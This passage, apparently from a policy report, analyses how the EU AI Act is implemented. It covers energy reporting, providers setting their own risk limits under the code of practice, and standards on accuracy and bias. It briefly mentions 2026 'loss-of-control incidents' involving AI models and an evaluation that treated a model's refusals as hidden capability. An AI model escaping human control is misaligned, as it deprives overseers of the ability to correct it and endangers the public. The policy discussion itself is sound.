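By then the Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend the text as he had suggested, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho asked the Commission to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual elements, and to address Lagodinsky's specific concerns about energy. He had also proposed that the Commission approve the code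 by implementing act, so she asked how it would decide whether to do that. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

The Commission's position has some merit. If it could rewrite a code after the chairs had finished, the code would become Commission rules that neither Parliament nor the member states could block. Companies might also hesitate to sign a text that the Commission could change afterwards.

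But the Commission could have dealt with Lagodinsky's problem without rewriting the code. It could have found the code adequate apart from the exception, or stated in the assessment that Annex XI still required an estimate. The test under Article 56 is whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which can only be judged duty by duty. The code can also be split up, since the Commission let xAI sign a single chapter. The Commission could also have added a sentence about energy to the guidelines on general-purpose models that it published eight days after the code.

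Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. As the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data. Encouragement does not bind the Commission, and an Ombudsman cannot strike out a line of the code or order a company to produce a figure. Her question about the implementing act had in any case lost its point in July, when the legislators abolished that power. (She has since made a separate request about AI standards, described in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).)

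### How a voluntary text can shrink a duty

The legal duty in Annex XI has not changed. A signatory that leaves the energy figure blank may be following the code but breaking the Act. The AI Office could use its new enforcement powers to demand an estimate, but the company could reply that the Commission had found the code adequate and had promised to supervise signatories by checking whether they followed it. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a large fine in those circumstances, even if it agreed with Lagodinsky about the Annex.

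The Commission alone enforces this duty, so in practice companies have to do only what it accepts as enough. Outsiders can't easily find out what it accepts, because the documentation is not public. The Act gives researchers no right to see signatories' forms, even to count how many have used the exception.

Dyson won its case against the vacuum-cleaner labels, which relied on a test with an empty dust container. It could challenge the test because the Commission had written it into a binding regulation, which the Court could then compare with the law. The energy exception, by contrast, is in a document that the Commission did not formally adopt, and the Commission's only decision about it was an opinion.

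If the code goes further than the Act, a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and defend its own approach. The people the Act was supposed to benefit have no such option if the code falls short. In this case only one figure in a confidential file is at stake, and the exception may apply to few companies. But the code could also fall short on a more important duty, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. An MEP could write another letter, but would have no stronger legal means of making the Commission respond.

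### The delegated act that could settle it

The legislators had provided a better way of dealing with missing energy data. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act setting methods for measuring and calculating energy use, so that providers' figures are comparable and the authorities can verify them. A method could include standard values for a company to use when its supplier will not share information. Parliament and the Council could block the act if they thought the method too lax, and anyone with standing could challenge it in court.

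The AI Office had this in mind while the chairs were still drafting. Two weeks after the first draft came out, Euronews (2024) reported that officials had told a public event they were asking providers to track the energy used in training and asking standards groups to look for a comparable method. Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Office, expected a delegated act to follow when the method was ready. Waiting for a sound method was sensible, but the code had to be ready first, so its drafters ended up deciding what a company without data should do.

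The Commission has moved slowly since then and has not announced a delegated act. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation for the study on 10 April 2026, with a deadline of 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the study as preparation for a measurement framework and perhaps an energy label for AI.

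If the Commission does write a method, it will have to choose whether to count the energy a model uses after training. On the code's form, companies report energy only for training and give a measure of computation for later use. The study covers energy in both phases, and Annex XI refers to the consumption "of the model" without specifying a phase. For a popular chatbot, answering users' questions can eventually take more electricity than training did, so including it would make some companies' figures much larger. The Commission would also have to decide whether the legislators who weakened the rules on this energy in 2023 meant to leave it out altogether.

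## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The legislators spelled out the duty behind the dispute over energy figures, but they gave no such detail on the much bigger question of how safe a model has to be before a company may release it. Article 55(1), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It sets no minimum reduction, so a provider that cuts a risk by only a tenth has still mitigated it.

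Choosing how much risk may remain is a value judgment. The code of practice's drafters didn't make it either, but wrote a procedure by which each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk.

### How a provider sets its own limit

Commitment 4 of the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out the procedure. A signatory first defines "systemic risk tiers". For the four risks on the main list, these are measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company might set one cyber tier at finding known flaws in software and the next at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If a new model reached the top tier, the company would have to add a higher one.

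The company describes its tiers in a safety framework, which it must give the AI Office unredacted within five business days of approving it. It must also explain in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier, estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. The hardest requirement is to show how its use of the tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together.

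The provider must leave a safety margin when it assesses a model, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities, users may get round the safeguards, and the model may improve later. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Defining risk limits in advance constrains a provider, but only up to a point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company that does this can't adjust its tolerance flexibly when a release is at stake. The provider may still raise a limit by updating its framework, but it has to record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office.

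The chapter gives almost no guidance on where to set the limit. Its glossary defines "acceptance criteria" as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their models' risks are acceptable, which is circular. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as best, so the standard depends partly on the industry's own practices.

Tiers also measure a model's capability rather than its risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers with mature safety-critical industries, which estimate how likely and how severe a harm is and compare the risk left after safeguards with criteria set beforehand. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. The code requires signatories to estimate probability and severity, but they may do so in words rather than numbers. A company can therefore rate a risk "moderate" and decide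 that moderate risks are acceptable without stating how many deaths it would count as moderate.

### The lighter route for similar models

A provider has fewer requirements to meet if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which it judges separately for each risk. The model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and if the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The provider then needn't bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

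This sensibly spares a small variant of an existing model a full set of outside tests. But the reference model need not have gone through the code's assessment. It can also be a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In effect, the drafters accepted the risk from mid-2025 models as a baseline without requiring anyone to estimate it.

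The baseline can also drift, because providers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the last one, and then becomes the reference for the next, the ability grows by 63% over ten models, although no single step looks material. A newer model has to complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference, which should catch some of this drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of the same "boiling frog" pattern across the industry, where developers compare each model with a moving baseline and nobody notices the total risk rising.

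### One test result, two decisions

In an invented example, two providers train equally capable models, and each tests whether its model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. In each test, 100 of 1,000 novices succeed without the model and 300 of 1,000 succeed with it. Both providers conclude that the model triples a novice's chance of success. Provider A has set its limit at a doubling and provider B at a fivefold rise, so only provider A's model exceeds its limit.

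To see what these limits might mean, suppose that without such models the chance of an attack by this route is one in 1,000 each year, that an attack would kill 10,000 people, and that the chance rises in proportion to the novices' success.

| | No model | Provider A's limit | The tested model | Provider B's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who succeed, out of 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
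| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Provider A has to stop, add safeguards such as filters, and test again, while Provider B can release the model as it is. A 20% safety margin wouldn't change that, because B would then stop at a fourfold rise and the measured rise was threefold. Both companies have measurable capability tiers, a safety margin and a written justification, so both can claim to follow the code.

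A better test wouldn't resolve the companies' disagreement. With 100 novices in each group, the same success rates would have been consistent with a rise of 1.6-fold to 5.8-fold at the 95% confidence level, and B might have held back out of caution. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold, clearly above A's limit and below B's. The companies then agree about the model's effect but still disagree about whether its benefits justify 20 more expected deaths a year.

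They could also disagree about whether to set limits in absolute numbers or ratios. A tripling from 100 to 300 novices in 1,000 is alarming, but a tripling from one to three in a million may not be, so the two kinds of limit might lead to different decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and formats. The AI Office might therefore be unable to tell that A and B had got the same result.

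### What the AI Office could do

Provider B must send the AI Office a report with a "detailed justification" for accepting the model's risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an explanation of how it decided, but it doesn't need approval. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends its reasons in an interim report. B's customers could be using the model before any official has read B's reasons for accepting a fivefold rise.

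If the Office disagreed, it could demand more information, test the model itself and eventually require B to restrict the model. B couldn't rely on its framework alone, since following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Officials could argue that B had failed to justify its limit, and cite A's stricter limit as evidence that a comparable company can work with a doubling.

But B could reply that the code let it choose its own limit. In court, the Commission would have to explain why a fivefold limit breaches a duty to "mitigate" when neither the Act nor the code contains a figure. Comparing B with A could also lead to weaker limits. If three other companies used a fivefold limit, A would be the outlier, and its managers might relax their own limit to keep up.

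The Office could avoid this argument by announcing a limit in advance. In the chapter's preamble, signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, so guidelines that treated anything above a doubling as unacceptable would put B under heavy pressure. The Commission could also impose binding common rules by implementing act, but only if it first found the code inadequate. None of its fourteen powers to adopt delegated acts covers the level of acceptable risk, so it can't set that level by delegated act, which Parliament could veto.

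The Commission has so far responded to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, Uuk reports. The open letter to EU leaders about those incidents complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify their evaluation results. Verification would catch a company that reported a doubling when the real result was a tripling, but it wouldn't help with provider B, which reported its result honestly.

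### Who decides inside the company

Commitment 8 of the code also describes who in a company answers for these judgments, and a provider that adopts this arrangement is presumed compliant. A board committee oversees risk management, and executives such as the head of research or product are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and conducts risk assessments, and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar assures the board that the system works.

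On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a study of Commitment 8. The study focuses on this allocation of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and relates the duties to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

The code itself is unclear about who makes the final decision to accept a risk. The drafters counted that decision as part of risk assessment, which the head of product manages as the risk's owner and the risk officer carries out, so a company could apparently give the decision to either. At provider B, the head of product might well find a fivefold rise acceptable when the risk officer did not.

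Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities. Such rules make it more likely that somebody will object to a reckless risk limit, but nearly everyone involved works for the company or is paid by it. A provider may consult the people who would bear the risk, but it doesn't have to give them a part in the decision.

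### "Judged to be acceptable"

For high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the legislators made acceptable risk a legal requirement. Under Article 9(5), a provider must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and the residual risk left after the safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable". The legislators did not specify who judges this. It will usually be the provider, because most providers of the systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often too abstract to apply without further assessment, part of which falls to the companies that supply or use the system.

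The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter. It would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase that came from EU law on medical devices. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts how the Commission objected in 2010 to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of further precautions. The standards body and the Commission then clarified that in Europe there was no "room for economic considerations". Taken literally, a duty to reduce risks as far as possible never ends, because a manufacturer can always add another safeguard. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

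Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which required the risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The final text kept Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped the word "reasonably" and the requirement to involve stakeholders. It also kept the Council's proposal to limit the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

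The role of cost remains unclear. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting the Act using a test from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, a company normally has to keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This would at least give companies and courts a question to answer. But someone would have to put a value in euros on the harm of wrongly rejecting a job application, and the company would be the first to do so.

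*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) makes the more basic objection that the proposal wrongly treated AI as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it. The proposal relied on experts, mostly the developers, to judge whether a system's risks were acceptable before it went on sale. The paper argues that trustworthiness requires continuing controls, communication and accountability, and depends on the institution using the system as well as on the software.

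Laux and colleagues concentrate on public services, where people often can't opt out. One of their examples is a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. Authorities have abandoned projects of this kind after widespread criticism. Residents would probably not have trusted the system even if its accuracy figures had been good. Laux and colleagues also draw on political theory to argue that knowing more about a risk doesn't entitle experts to more political power over it.

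This dispute is partly about the word "trustworthy", which describes an aim of the Act. No provider has to prove that the public trusts its product. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the final version requires some users of those systems, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The argument about who judges whether a risk is acceptable is harder to answer. It applies to the final Article 9, and even more to general-purpose models, which can affect people who have never used one.

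### A private limit or a public one

Providers know things about their models that officials don't, such as how they trained them and which safeguards failed in testing. This is a good reason for providers to run the tests, but a much weaker reason for them to set the limit on acceptable risk. Knowing that a model triples a novice's success rate doesn't help anyone decide whether that increase is acceptable. Providers also earn the revenue from a release, while other people bear most of the danger.

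Poor measurement is a better reason to leave the limit with providers, but it is mainly a reason for wide safety margins, whoever sets the limit. Nobody knows how to convert a laboratory test with novices into a yearly chance of attack, and in practice most of the figures in the table would be guesses. A legal limit based on today's tests might soon mean little, as has partly happened with the compute threshold, but companies have to set their own limits with the same poor measurements.

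Providers can also rewrite their frameworks in a few weeks, whereas the chairs spent nine months drafting the chapter. Tests need frequent revision, but the risk a society will accept for a new product probably changes much more slowly. Legislators could therefore set a limit in terms of harm, such as the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and let experts update the tests.

Regulators in other industries have set limits of roughly that kind. Under European certification rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1986, after several years of public comment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. For AI, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has specified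 acceptable risk in measurable terms. A public limit would treat A and B alike, and anyone who thought it too lax would know who was responsible for it.

Aircraft engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail, and those failures aren't deliberate. The chance that somebody misuses an AI model is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people want to, how skilled they are and what they learn from each other. If the law demanded a probability of one in a billion, companies would produce calculations that reached it, and officials would have no good way to check them. Medical-device makers already kept unfavourable calculations in a separate file.

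A public procedure might avoid some of these problems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to give detailed guidance on which risks are acceptable, or to take part in those judgments. They also want affected people to have a meaningful say. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, considers fixed safety standards too optimistic. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make value judgments, and that providers disclose what they decided at each one.

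One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This was a cautious choice to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them. OpenAI disclosed it, but readers of the document could easily mistake it for a technical detail. GovAI also recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks and a named response for each capability threshold, which would make providers easier to compare.

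Such rules would let everyone see that A stops at a doubling and B at a fivefold rise, but B could still release its model. Disclosure might even make matters worse if A's managers saw that B had used a laxer limit without getting into trouble.

The AI Office could combine disclosure with a ceiling for each of the four risks that every signatory already has to assess. It would choose a common test for each risk, set the highest result it would accept, and leave providers free to be stricter. Any ceiling would be partly arbitrary, and the Office would have to revise it as the tests improved. The Office could publish the ceilings as guidelines within months, but Parliament and the Council would have no vote on them. To set the ceilings themselves, they would have to amend Article 55.

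## Technical standards for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will get most of their detailed instructions from technical standards. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985. Legislators write broad "essential requirements" (a product-safety term unrelated to the treaty rule on essential elements) into law and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. This works well for lifts because engineers largely agree on what makes a lift safe. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and "appropriate" measures against bias, and engineers have no special authority to decide what is appropriate.

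### How a standard gains legal effect

A standard normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission requests it, after a vote by a committee of member states. It first requested AI standards in 2023, before the legislators had passed the Act, and issued a revised request in 2025.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, write a draft.
3. The national standards bodies put the draft out for public comment and vote on it.
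4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The standard has no legal effect until the fifth step, when systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity under Article 40. A standard matters even more for biometric systems, because Article 43 lets a provider that applies it in full assess its own system instead of paying an outside body to do so.

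One standard, EN 18286, has completed all five steps. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standards on accuracy and bias, which raise harder value judgments, are still drafts.

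The Commission can influence a draft without writing it. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management under the Act, because a company that follows it mainly manages risks to its own objectives, whereas the legislators wanted providers to manage risks to other people.

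The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for its final check of a standard. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be objectively verifiable, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can hardly meet all these criteria when the law uses a word like "appropriate". Setting a minimum accuracy means interpreting the law, but omitting it leaves the choice to whoever applies the standard.

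Parliament has no veto over any of these steps. Once the reference is in the Official Journal, Parliament or a member state can object that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### When there is no standard

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called "common specifications". Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, just as if they had followed a harmonised standard. The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it asked the standards bodies for a standard and they refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or did not adequately address fundamental rights. It must also be the case that the Official Journal has no reference to a suitable harmonised standard and none is expected within a reasonable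 time.

Common specifications are implementing acts, so the member states' committee can block them but Parliament can't. They also constrain providers more than a standard does, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The standards bodies missed their deadline, which helped to open the way for the Commission to set common specifications itself. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. It has a practical reason to wait, since it would need much the same experts to write its own rules. But guidance would also let it avoid the committee's vote.

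### How accurate is accurate enough?

In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission explained that "accuracy" in Article 15 means a system's ability to do the job it was designed for, which is broader than the statistical measure of that name. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) sets out four choices that an evaluator has to make before anyone can judge whether a system is accurate enough, and illustrates them with software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma.

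The evaluator has to choose what to measure. One melanoma app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by never reporting it. Suppose 10,000 people use an app and 20 of them have melanoma. The table compares a program that always answers "no melanoma" with two invented programs that check for it.

| | Always "no" | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
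| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Healthy people sent to a doctor, out of 9,980 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| F1 score (from 0 to 1) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Ranked by plain accuracy, the useless program comes first and the one that finds the most cancers comes last. Of the other two, A finds six more melanomas than B but sends 450 more healthy people to a doctor. Whether A is better therefore depends on whether you think missing one melanoma is worse than 75 false alarms. Doctors can estimate how many of the missed patients will die and how many of the healthy ones will have a needless biopsy, but those estimates don't determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a number exists is controversial,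 because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

Evaluators often combine several measures into a single score, using a formula that fixes how much each one counts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates among people with and without melanoma, and it is higher for program A. The F1 score combines the share of melanomas found with the share of alarms that are genuine, and it is about four times as high for program B. Both scores are in common use. A provider that reported only one could make either program look clearly better, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting the underlying measures separately.

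The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a program finds 90% of melanomas on light skin and 60% on dark skin. If the provider tests it on 190 melanomas on light skin and 10 on dark skin, the program finds 171 and 6 of them, or 88.5% overall. With 100 of each, it would find 75%. The first test also reveals very little about dark skin, because a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Getting enough cases from each group becomes harder as more groups are added. A provider can balance its data by sex and by ethnicity and still have too few black women to notice that the program works poorly for them.

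Finally, the provider has to choose a pass mark. If a program must find at least 85% of melanomas, A passes and B fails. If at least one in ten of its alarms must be genuine, B passes and A fails, because only 18 of A's 518 alarms are genuine.

The legislators require providers to list their measures, justify them and report accuracy for the relevant groups, but they did not prescribe a measure or say what a good justification looks like. The standards bodies are now drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle these points, because EU standard-setters usually avoid hard normative questions and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates for so many different uses. They expect the standard to describe a procedure and leave the main choices to the provider.

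A committee of engineers has good reason not to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. But if the standard only requires providers to choose and justify their own minimum level of accuracy, a provider that does so might gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that its system is legally presumed accurate enough, although nobody else has agreed to that minimum. The authorities would then have to prove that it was too low. The Commission could avoid this by restricting the standard's reference in the Official Journal, so that the presumption covers the testing procedure but not the level of accuracy that the provider chose.

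An outside body would examine a melanoma app, because EU law treats it as a medical device, but most providers of systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, will check their own choices.

### Conflicting measures of fairness

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. Providers need a measure of fairness to test for bias, and the usual measures can conflict.

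Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines two groups of 100 job applicants each, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. If the first group is men and the second is women, a screening program might recommend 40 of the 50 qualified men and 5 of the 50 unqualified men. Its maker could offer two versions that differ only in which women they recommend.

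| Measure | Men | Women, version 1 | Women, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom it recommends | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants whom it recommends | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| All applicants whom it recommends | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

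Version 1 makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes, but its recommendations are less reliable for women, and an employer who notices may start to discount them. Version 2 is equally reliable for both, but an unqualified man is four times as likely as an unqualified woman to be recommended. Neither version recommends equal shares of men and women. To match the 45 men, the program would have to recommend 45 women, at least 25 of them unqualified.

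Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless it removes the mistakes as well. The reliability of a recommendation follows from three numbers:

reliability = (q × h) ÷ (q × h + (1 − q) × e)

Here q is the share of the group that is qualified, h is the share of qualified people whom the program recommends, and e is the share of unqualified people whom it recommends. For men this gives 0.4 ÷ 0.45, or 89%. In version 1, h and e are the same for women as for men, but q is 0.2, which gives 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67%. When the groups have different shares of qualified applicants and the program recommends some unqualified people, equal error rates make its recommendations more reliable for one group than for the other.

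Which measure is fairest depends partly on why only 20 women count as qualified. If "qualified" means resembling the people the company hired before, and the company used to turn good women away, equal error rates will reproduce the old discrimination. An investigation might establish that history, but people who agree on it may still disagree about whether today's male applicants should bear some of the burden of correcting it.

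Existing discrimination law is also hard to turn into a formula. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Judges have to weigh that case by case. The legislators did not define "bias" in the Act, and Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever measure makes its program look fair. For example, the seller of version 1 could truthfully advertise equal error rates, and the seller of version 2 equal reliability.

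JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the drafters acknowledge that a provider can't optimise all the measures at once, and they leave the choice to the provider. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting with those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and then choose and justify a measure for each risk. It must also set the error it will tolerate before running the tests, and record all of this in a "bias profile".

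Fixing the tolerance first is a safeguard, but it is weaker against a provider that already knows roughly how its program behaves and chooses the measure to suit. The draft requires tests of the data and the program's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. If recruiters follow the program's advice about men but second-guess its advice about women, hiring could be unfair even when the output is fair by the chosen measure.

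The bias profile goes to the authorities on request, and applicants have no right to see it. Napolitano argues that people can't contest a choice they can't see, and points to job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics. French and Dutch equality bodies found Facebook's system discriminatory, but only after the campaign group Global Witness had investigated it. Meta's reply, that the system shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested, also reflects a view about what is fair.

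### The courts treat standards as law

In 2016 the Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards in a case about an Irish building. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The company sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone.

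The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (C-613/14) that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference. That role makes standards harder to challenge under *Meroni*, as long as the Commission actually checks what the experts have written.

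The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract. By the same reasoning, a woman rejected by a hiring program should be able to sue for discrimination even if the provider followed the bias standard, because following it would support a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act.

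If standards are law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies usually charge for copies. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the refusal (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P).

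The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards once they are part of EU law, which for the AI Act means after the Official Journal has published their references. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. On that reading, a campaigner can get the finished bias standard for free but can't find out who argued for making real-world tests optional.

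### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders can't easily establish what share of JTC 21's experts work for industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that had complained about the code of practice, told the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission had no official figures, but cited a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

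The survey isn't strong evidence against the complaint. An independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the public can't access the platform that holds the results. The membership list shows which national standards body sent each expert but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what without consent, apart from what is in the official minutes. Even a full head count wouldn't show how regularly each expert takes part. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, which a small charity usually can't afford.

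Other interests are also represented. The European Commission lists four groups that receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management. ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The environmental group mostly just follows the work. The four groups' average EU grants range from €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and this money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

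The Commission considers a central role for industry reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. The complainant proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this because it would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why the experts' employers should be secret, since JTC 21 could disclose the employers without excluding any experts.

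CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. They mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating bodies.

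The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court's ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* covered finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Neither the Commission nor campaigners can therefore cite the ruling to settle whether those documents must be disclosed.

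Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. Two days later, her office announced that she had asked the Commission to get the standards bodies to work more openly. Her suggestions are not binding on the Commission, CEN or CENELEC.

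### How late standards moved the law

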